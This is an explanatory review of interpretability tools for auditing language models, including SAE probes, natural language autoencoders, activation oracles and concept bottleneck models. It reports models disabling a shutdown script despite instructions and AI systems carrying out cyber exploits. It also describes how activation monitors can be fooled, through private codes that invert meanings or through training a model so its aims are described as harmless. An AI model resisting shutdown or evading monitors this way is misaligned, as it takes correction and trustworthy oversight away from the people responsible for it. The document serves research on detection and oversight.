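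Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They mostly used Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and repeated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and with four other standard classifiers.

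With 113 tasks and several kinds of SAE, some SAE probe was bound to win somewhere by luck. To avoid being misled by this, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

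They then tried conditions that should have suited SAEs better, cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, and flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as prompts in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, ordinary logistic regression generalised better than SAE probes.

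One of the eight tasks, in which the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", shows what went wrong. One SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature was most active on the English phrase and did not activate on the French one at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", gave no sign that it was specific to English. An auditor monitoring a "deception" feature would have to worry that it was also narrower than its label, in addition to worrying about absorption.

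The SAE did have one success, on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single feature often didn't match the official labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. The majority label from three language models differed from the dataset's label on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels, which makes sense because the SAE had learned the feature without those labels. But the logistic regression's mistakes also led the researchers to suspect the labels, and both methods had about the same accuracy overall.

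Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That work used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers let them weigh all the tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. The researchers also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found a small upward trend that wasn't statistically significant.

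*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested steering as well as detection, on 500 concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote some texts without the concept and some that included it, with instructions to avoid copying words from its definition. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025), by Peng, Movva and colleagues, summarises the results. Four other methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did, including logistic regression and asking a language model. For steering, *AxBench* increased the SAE feature that best predicted the concept, and another language model judged whether the response was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Prompting the model to include the concept worked better, as did fine-tuning the model.

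A later result makes the steering comparison look less bad for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed how they selected and labelled the features. With their method, SAE steering came close to LoRA, the benchmark's reference method, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. So part of the SAEs' poor showing on *AxBench* came from picking the wrong features. However, the new selection method is supervised, meaning it uses labelled data, so the researchers had to start from the concept to get the best results from the dictionary. The result also doesn't make SAEs look any better as detectors.

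Jørgensen and Hansen also found that good steering may not require very sparse SAEs. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more features active at once made better probes. Researchers wanted sparsity mainly because they hoped it would make features readable, so the most readable dictionary may not be the most useful one for an auditor who already has a concept in mind.

These comparisons are good evidence about concepts that people can easily label correctly, but weaker evidence about audits. To detect whether an athlete plays basketball, a detector only has to recover a fact about the world from the activations. An auditor checking for deception needs to detect a fact about the model itself, and may have no reliable labels to train on. The first two comparisons also aren't fully independent, since Nanda was the senior author of Kantamneni and colleagues' study and a member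 of the DeepMind team.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues think that the poor results and the enthusiasm for SAEs come from different tasks. The poor results are in detection and steering, where someone supplies a concept and the method has to act on it. SAEs have done well in tasks where the method has to produce the concept itself. For example, researchers can train an SAE on numerical representations of thousands of news headlines, then look for features that predict how many readers clicked on each one. They don't have to guess beforehand that questions or economic inequality might matter. An auditor could do the same with transcripts, looking for features that predict a model's bad behaviour.

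They also attribute the poor results to SAE features containing less information about a token than the original activation does. When there is a labelled dataset to train a probe on, losing that information mostly hurts the probe's performance. But an SAE can list candidate concepts, which a logistic regression can't do.

This argument has held up fairly well, though its authors have softened it. The 2025 title included an instruction not to use SAEs to act on known concepts. *Position*, the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, drops that instruction from its title, and its abstract says only that SAEs "may be less effective" at such tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is a reason for the softer wording.

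If Peng and colleagues are right, an auditor could use an SAE first and then a probe. The auditor would search the SAE's features for something suspicious. Whatever they found would then be a known concept, so they could collect examples of it and train a probe, which would probably detect it better than the original feature. In Anthropic's procedure from June 2026, researchers find a feature and then use that same feature as a monitor, without training a probe.

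How much SAEs help safety depends on how good they are at discovery compared with simpler methods, and there is less evidence about that. Dictionaries tend to omit rare concepts, which are the ones an auditor is least likely to think of. In the discussion of DeepMind's results, one participant wrote that SAEs are best thought of as unsupervised learning, like clustering, and that it was still unclear whether they suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

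Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, raised a different objection in the same discussion. He thought DeepMind's probing experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not what people had hoped for from SAEs. He didn't see a strong reason to expect such classifiers to generalise better. Even if an SAE broke activations into human concepts perfectly, he argued, a probe restricted to a few of its features might generalise no better than an ordinary probe.

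I think this is right about a perfect dictionary, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own study. But the "living room" result doesn't depend on it, because the feature itself was narrower than its label. That is a fault in the dictionary regardless of how the probe uses it.

Marks said a fairer test would let people use what they know about the features, keeping the relevant ones and discarding the rest. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, with a language model in place of the person. The model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the researchers dropped the low-ranked ones. On two of the three tasks, this raised the AUC on altered data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the alteration had reduced it.

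Marks also expects most of the value of interpretability to come from concepts that are known but hard to isolate with data, and only about 35% from discovering problems that nobody anticipated. His example is a model that tells people what they believe is correct instead of what it believes itself. The two behaviors produce different outputs only where people are wrong, and people may not know which examples those are, so they can't label them. A probe can't learn a distinction that is missing from its training data, but someone who could read the features might be able to see which behavior the model has. Another participant doubted that this would come up much in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

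One commenter suggested that the model may not use our concept of harmful intent but a slightly different one, "schmarmful" intent, which the commenter imagined as having a correlation of 0.98 with ours. An SAE that found the schmarmful feature would have described the model correctly and still lost to a probe on a human-labelled benchmark. One set of features may therefore not do both jobs, because predicting the model's behaviour requires the model's concept and catching harmful requests requires ours. The commenter proposed testing SAEs on how well they predict a model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of on human labels.

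### Two research teams change their priorities

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act as agents. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations at a given sparsity. Looking back, they couldn't say what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant for anything they wanted to do. They had learned much more from trying SAEs on actual tasks.

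They now recommend choosing a task where success would be real evidence of progress on safety, and trying the simplest methods first. In one case, models working through maths problems sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down, even after researchers had asked them to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

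The team still allows for basic research. They call ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several, and continue to value SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for. They also say researchers can follow their curiosity, but should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then test what they have found on an objective task. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would be useful within ten years. This is a fair objection to applying the rule to the whole field, but a weaker one to a single team's choice, particularly if advanced AI may arrive within a few years.

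Anthropic's team made a similar move over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and how their training generalises, and is studying model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

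One of Lindsey's reasons weakens the lesson of the shutdown case. Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the important thinking appears there, and newer models can do more of it without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes detectors that read activations more valuable, but it doesn't require a complete list of features.

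Lindsey's other main reason is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in ways that now need investigating, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. Investigators have to work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and explain it to the public. A probe can help them find the relevant moments in a transcript, but they can't tell from its score alone why the model acted.

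## The case for translating activations into sentences

A list of active features may explain a model's action no better than a probe's score does. "The model believes the user is lying" and "the model is lying to the user" involve nearly the same concepts, so a dictionary could return features for the model, the user and lying in both cases. The auditor could tell the cases apart only if the dictionary also had features for who is lying to whom, which a sentence can express.

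Sentences also suit rare concepts better than SAE features do, because a language model can describe a concept in ordinary words even if the SAE has no feature for it. And an auditor who reads a description doesn't have to know beforehand what to look for.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that produces such descriptions, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). They trained NLAs on three Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. According to Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the motive was that trained researchers have to interpret what SAEs and attribution graphs produce, whereas anyone can read a paragraph. In one auditing game, NLAs helped AI auditors identify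 a planted motive that the NLAs' training text never mentioned, which gave early support to the hope about rare concepts.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA uses three copies of the model under study. A frozen copy, the target, supplies the activations. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the text preserves enough information, the rebuilt activation will be close to the original.

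The researchers take an activation h from one layer of the target, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length one. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder token. A language model normally begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, but the researchers replace the placeholder's list with h multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description z of four or five short passages, one token at a time.

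The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z inside another fixed prompt. The researchers take its activation at the last token, multiply it by a learned matrix and add a learned vector, which gives the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is also the first term of an SAE's loss. The text replaces the SAE's list of feature strengths, so there is no sparsity penalty. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

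1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first cut ordinary texts off at random points, recorded the target's activation at each cut, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text before the cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start, the reconstructions usually explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

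The main training stage drops the summaries and uses reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Suppose four descriptions give errors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Training makes the two with errors below the average of 0.65 more likely and the other two less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount to the variance explained, which reached 60 to 80%.

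### What keeps the text readable

The loss would be just as low if the verbalizer wrote gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages large shifts from its initial word probabilities.

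The verbalizer could also get a low loss by copying the context instead of explaining the activation. *Why wouldn't the analytical optimum of Natural Language Autoencoders just be regurgitating the context?*, an online post, argues that the best text for rebuilding an activation is the text that produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some verbatim quotation, but their explanations are under 500 tokens and the contexts are longer, so the verbalizer can't copy everything. They accept that with enough training, copying or a hidden code could replace explanation.

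A drawback of this style is that part of every explanation may be Opus 4.5's idea of what a model's thoughts sound like, as the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out, because the prompt for the summaries asked Opus to describe what a language model must be "thinking about". In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, participants in MATS, a research training programme, tested how long such borrowed material lasts by adding to every summary a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies carries no information about the activation. This suggests that training removes irrelevant opinions, but it doesn't show that training also removes false statements.

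Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code in the explanations by changing their wording while keeping their meaning. If the reconstructor relied on particular words or their order, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

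These tests could still miss a code in which words consistently have the wrong meaning. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "honest" for "deceptive" and "deceptive" for "honest", and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every reconstruction would be as good as before, but an auditor would believe the opposite of the truth. Translating the text into French would preserve the mistake. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that no reconstruction score can detect this kind of relabelling.

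Private codes do arise in practice, at least in small systems. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false statements. Replacing the reconstructor with an independently trained one exposed the code. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Denamganaï made a similar comparison on two of the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and found private conventions in the Gemma-3-12B NLA but not in the Qwen2.5-7B one.

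### False claims in readable sentences

More often, the text is in plain English but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations into claims and check them against the text the target had read. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims about themes were right 64% of the time, claims about named entities 28%, and claims about details 24%. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

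The researchers had some reason to expect training to reduce false claims, because deleting true claims from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. So they read explanations for their themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and try to confirm anything important by another method.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran the method on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as training improved reconstruction. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93% of claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a judge model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates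 97 to 99% of the time. So the explanations contain a lot of information about the activation, even though the text doesn't support most of their claims.

The MATS experiment shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations well even when very little of what it writes is true. The participants warm-started one NLA on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA explained 70% of the variance and the second explained 68%, although 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. One likely reason the second NLA reconstructed activations so well is that the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the participants trained an NLA to write only about the final token, it explained 67% of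 the variance.

Dingeto reached a similar conclusion by changing one specific claim at a time in a released NLA's explanations. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The test isn't very sensitive, so 2% is a lower bound, but the result suggests that the reconstruction score mostly reflects an explanation's gist.

Most of these checks compare the explanation with the source text, but auditors hope to learn things that aren't in the text. If an NLA correctly described a plan that the model hadn't yet acted on, Lek and colleagues would count the claim as unsupported. Their percentages therefore don't measure how often claims about the model's thinking are wrong. Nobody knows that error rate, but an NLA that invents quotations may well invent motives too.

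Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly narrows this to east or west. The best single guess is the average of the possible directions, which is zero both before and after the narrowing, so the loss doesn't reward the verbalizer for this information. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. Knowing that the direction is east or west now helps, because it rules out directions that are still plausible given the noisy copy. On three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

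The simplest remedy is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added such a reward for the last 50 steps of training, and accuracy improved substantially. When they applied it throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, and an auditor could already check those.

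### What an auditor can learn from the text

Bazzani and Mossing provide some of the best evidence that the text can be informative. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, about a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The activations apparently held information that the model couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the document alone. The descriptions may therefore help most when auditors have no reader stronger than the model they are auditing.

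Denamganaï tested whether a reader can use the NLA's text to tell a true account of a conversation from a close but false one. Scores run from 0% for a baseline with shuffled evidence to 100% for perfect ranking. For the Qwen model, readers who only had to identify the right conversation scored 58 to 74%. When the rival accounts differed from the true one in a claim or two, a language model reading the NLA's text scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same language model scored 92 to 100% when it read the transcript. The transcript does at least as well on such questions because the activation is computed from the transcript and the explanation from the activation, so neither step can add information about what the transcript contains.

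Auditors care more about questions they can't answer from the transcript. Denamganaï put hints into multiple-choice questions and reran the models without them to find out when the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little from them. Bazzani and Mossing also used hints, and found that neither their improvements nor longer training helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe result is evidence against that explanation, though it comes from different models and prompts.

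In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise the underlying philosophical objection that a successful reconstruction shows that a sentence is enough to identify an activation, but not that it describes what the activation does. A fingerprint identifies a person without describing them in the same way. They think researchers should test an explanation independently of the method that produced it, as Anthropic's team did with the Dallas question.

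Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran tests of this kind. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and it completed the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave odd numbers much more often.

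The number test is the more convincing of the two, because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but not that the researchers have found a belief. A representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way. The distinction may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to predict behaviour, but it matters when deciding whether a model intended to deceive.

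### Asking questions about an activation

An auditor who wants to know about a hint could ask about it directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

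h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In these examples, it answers questions about hidden instructions, makes yes-or-no classifications, or predicts the words before or after the activation. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

The oracles could answer questions unlike their training examples. When tested on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without using it, an oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles often give wrong answers and don't indicate when an answer is uncertain.

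A question gives the oracle a cue. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle, as a capable language model, can invent a plausible answer without getting it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to something an NLA mentions unprompted. When they turned their own NLAs into oracles, simple rewording of a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

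*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made things up when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from recovering the nearby text and answering from that. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that some of the poor results reflected bad measurement. On a test for flattery, an oracle was 50% accurate because it nearly always answered "no", but its relative confidence in "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.83. They also improved reliability by asking each question ten times and keeping only answers on which at least eight samples agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% for single answers to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of cases.

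A concept-bottleneck decoder makes it easier to see where an answer came from. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to compress activations into a few active concepts and a decoder to predict upcoming text from those concepts. The decoder also has to answer questions through these concepts, so an auditor can inspect the ones behind an answer. Training requires only ordinary web text, without labelled examples. However, the method reintroduces a learned list of concepts, which can omit the one the auditor needs. Without an extra loss to keep rare concepts in use, the concepts' readability and coverage stopped improving or got worse.

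### What verbalization costs and what it leaves out

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. Describing one activation in each of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's recent investigation would take about 240 billion tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

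Averaging activations before describing them reduces computation but has the same drawback as averaging them for an SAE. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging on cases in which a model had invented a result and not disclosed it. Wider windows revealed the invention more often, until the window became longer than the invented passage. But a secret word became harder to find with each increase in width, because its traces were concentrated at the start of the reply.

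The choice of layer can also hide information. In Anthropic's auditing game, NLAs at a later layer described some of the model's odd habits, but only an NLA trained near the middle described the idea that connected them. Bazzani and Mossing fed their verbalizer 28 layers at once, and it became better at finding secret words and concepts that the researchers had inserted at early layers.

Even a perfect NLA would describe only what the model represents at one point, not how it computed that information. The researchers also can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence, and the verbalizer could draw an inference that the target model never made. SAEs and linear probes are too simple to draw many such inferences, but they may miss information stored nonlinearly that a verbalizer could read.

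Some information may also be impossible for the model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a particular input triggers. A model might be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it. The researchers haven't found this to be an obstacle so far, but an auditor who relied only on NLAs might not notice what was missing.

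### Training a model against its own reader

An NLA's target model is frozen, so nothing rewards it for having activations whose descriptions read well. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that this would change if developers rewarded a model when the NLA's description of its activations looked harmless. The model could earn the reward by dropping its bad aims, or by representing them in a way that the verbalizer describes as harmless. An auditor reading only the descriptions couldn't tell which had happened. The commentary suggests that buyers ask a developer whether it used NLA descriptions in any part of a model's training.

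Dingeto also proposes training the target, but with a different reward. Dingeto trains small linear classifiers alongside the model to predict chosen facts about the text from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts readable, whether they look good or bad. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, a separately trained probe distinguished true claims in NLA explanations from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, up from 0.82 without this training. When an adversary rewrote explanations to contain lies and still score well on reconstruction, the probe's AUC was 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. The method only protects facts chosen in advance, and Dingeto tested it on words in a text, which are much easier to label than a model's aims.

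## The case for building human concepts into the model

Dingeto's training keeps chosen facts readable in a model's activations, but the model can still compute its answers without using them. A more ambitious plan is to choose human concepts first and make the model compute its answers from them. The argument is that if auditors need human concepts, building them in this way means nobody has to translate the model's computation into those concepts afterwards.

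Supporters of this plan have good reasons to distrust translation. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, by Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, points out that researchers can break up a model's activations along infinitely many directions and have no ground truth for preferring one set to another. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, for example, had features that depended on the random seed. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), also at Guide Labs, add that two training runs can produce models that perform equally well but work differently inside, so even a faithful explanation of one may be wrong about the other. If developers fix the list of concepts before training, every run has the same list, with the same role in computing the output. A regulator could ask developers to include "the user is lying" and would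 know where to look for it in any model trained that way.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned an older idea from image recognition into a simple recipe for modern networks. The model has two parts. The first, g, takes an input x, such as an x-ray of a knee, and predicts the values of some named concepts, such as "bone spur" and "narrow joint space". The second, f, predicts the answer, in this case how severe the arthritis is, and sees only the concepts. Each training example needs the true concept values c as well as the right answer y. When researchers train the two parts together, they minimise the sum of this loss over the examples:

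L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term is the error in the answer, the second adds up the errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. If λ is zero, this is an ordinary network whose middle units can represent anything. Researchers can also train g on the concepts alone and train f separately, on either g's predictions or the true concepts.

The bottleneck lowered accuracy only slightly, if at all, in these tests. On 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use for grading, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, it got 19.9% of species wrong, compared with 17.5%. When the researchers moved the birds onto unfamiliar backgrounds, the bottleneck model got 48% wrong and the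 ordinary network 63%. The bottleneck model also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear probes on an ordinary network, getting 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for the probes. So an ordinary network may not represent human concepts in a form that a simple probe can recover well, and training on the concepts helps.

The main attraction was that people could correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite that value and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true concept values, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on x-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, correcting the concepts made the predictions slightly worse, because the second part of the model was relying on information in the units other than the concepts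 they were named for.

### How concepts leak

Researchers call this problem leakage. Suppose that two species of bird both have black wings, and that one always appears over water and the other over land. The "wing is black" unit should give the same value for both, say 0.725 in poor light. Instead it outputs 0.71 for birds over land and 0.74 for birds over water. Anyone reading the bottleneck would take both values to mean "probably black", which is correct. But a later layer can compute

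100 × (output − 0.725)

which is −1.5 over land and +1.5 over water. A logistic function turns these scores into an 18% or 82% probability that the bird is the water species. The answer now depends on the background, which isn't on the list of concepts.

Joint training strongly rewards this. With the usual logarithmic loss, outputting 0.71 and 0.74 instead of 0.725 raises the average concept loss by about 0.0002, while the loss for the answer falls from 0.69 to 0.20. It can also make corrections go wrong. If a person changes "wing is black" to 1, the later layer computes a score of 27.5, and the model predicts the water species with almost complete certainty for any black-winged bird.

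One way to try to prevent leakage is to train the concept part first, before it has any information about the final task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage can still occur. The model had to say whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only its estimated probabilities for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A model given only those true values would be right 50% of the time, but this one was right 69% of the time. The estimated probability that an image shows a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it varies with the shape of the digit. The "is a 4" probability closely followed the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough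 to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Another repair is to leave some units unnamed, so that they can hold information missing from the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on a model trained to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. They first gave the model concepts for the signs of only two numbers. When exactly one of those two is positive, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the third number, and a model without it can only guess, which limits the AUC to 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so the sign of the third number had to be passing through the two named units. Adding an unnamed unit did not fix this. The new unit didn't reliably represent the missing sign from one run to the next, and it sometimes held information about the named concepts instead.

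They also tested a method that makes the concept units uncorrelated with one another, and could still predict each concept from the units for the other concepts. Uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it has no correlation with its square, even though it determines the square.

Rounding every concept to yes or no removes the second decimal, which stops the leak in the bird example. But it also throws away the model's uncertainty, and it doesn't help if there are enough concepts for the pattern of answers to be informative. Twenty yes-or-no units have over a million possible patterns. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured more about the images than one might expect.

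Leakage is hard to notice because it usually helps accuracy, or at least doesn't reduce it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the soft scores ĉ provide about the answer y beyond what the yes-or-no concepts c provide:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the two species in the bird example are equally common, knowing that the wing is black leaves one bit of uncertainty. The second decimal removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a more practical check. Researchers predict the answer using only the model's values for the concepts least related to it, then compare the accuracy with what the true values would allow. If the model's values give higher accuracy, they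 contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

Newer designs leak less, at least on small classification tasks. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty for leakage to the training loss, which greatly reduced leakage with a limited loss of accuracy. Adding the method's components to another model improved concept detection on one dataset and made it slightly worse on another. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained models on concept labels shuffled between images, so the labels contained no information about the image or the answer. Its own design showed no sign of leakage in these tests, but a label-free model, which does without hand-labelled concepts, leaked strongly. The label-free result is discouraging for language models, because a trillion tokens are too many to label by hand.

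### A language model built on named concepts

Guide Labs had to solve this labelling problem before it could train Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into over 33,000 concepts. They then trained a model to label passages of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose, totalling over a trillion tokens. The concepts are in human terms, but people didn't choose them one at a time.

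The company's release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, describes three channels between the model's last layer and its output. One has the roughly 33,000 named concepts, another has about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and a residual has everything else. Every concept has a strength and a direction, and the model adds them up. If w_y is the direction that the model uses to score token y, the score is

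Σₖ cₖ(eₖ · w_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(dⱼ · w_y) + r · w_y

Here cₖ and eₖ are the strength and direction of a named concept, uⱼ and dⱼ are those of a learned one, and r is the residual. An auditor can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score. An attribution graph can't provide these exact amounts for a whole model, because it describes a substitute network.

After the last stage of training, concepts accounted for 0.893 of the model's output by Guide Labs' measure, up from 0.851 after the first stage. The measure compares all concepts, including the 100,000 that the model learned for itself, with the residual. The share that passes through concepts named in advance must therefore be smaller, and further from the supporters' ideal. The model also uses up to 128 learned concepts at a time, compared with 32 named ones. To read the learned concepts, an auditor has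 to label them after training, as with an SAE.

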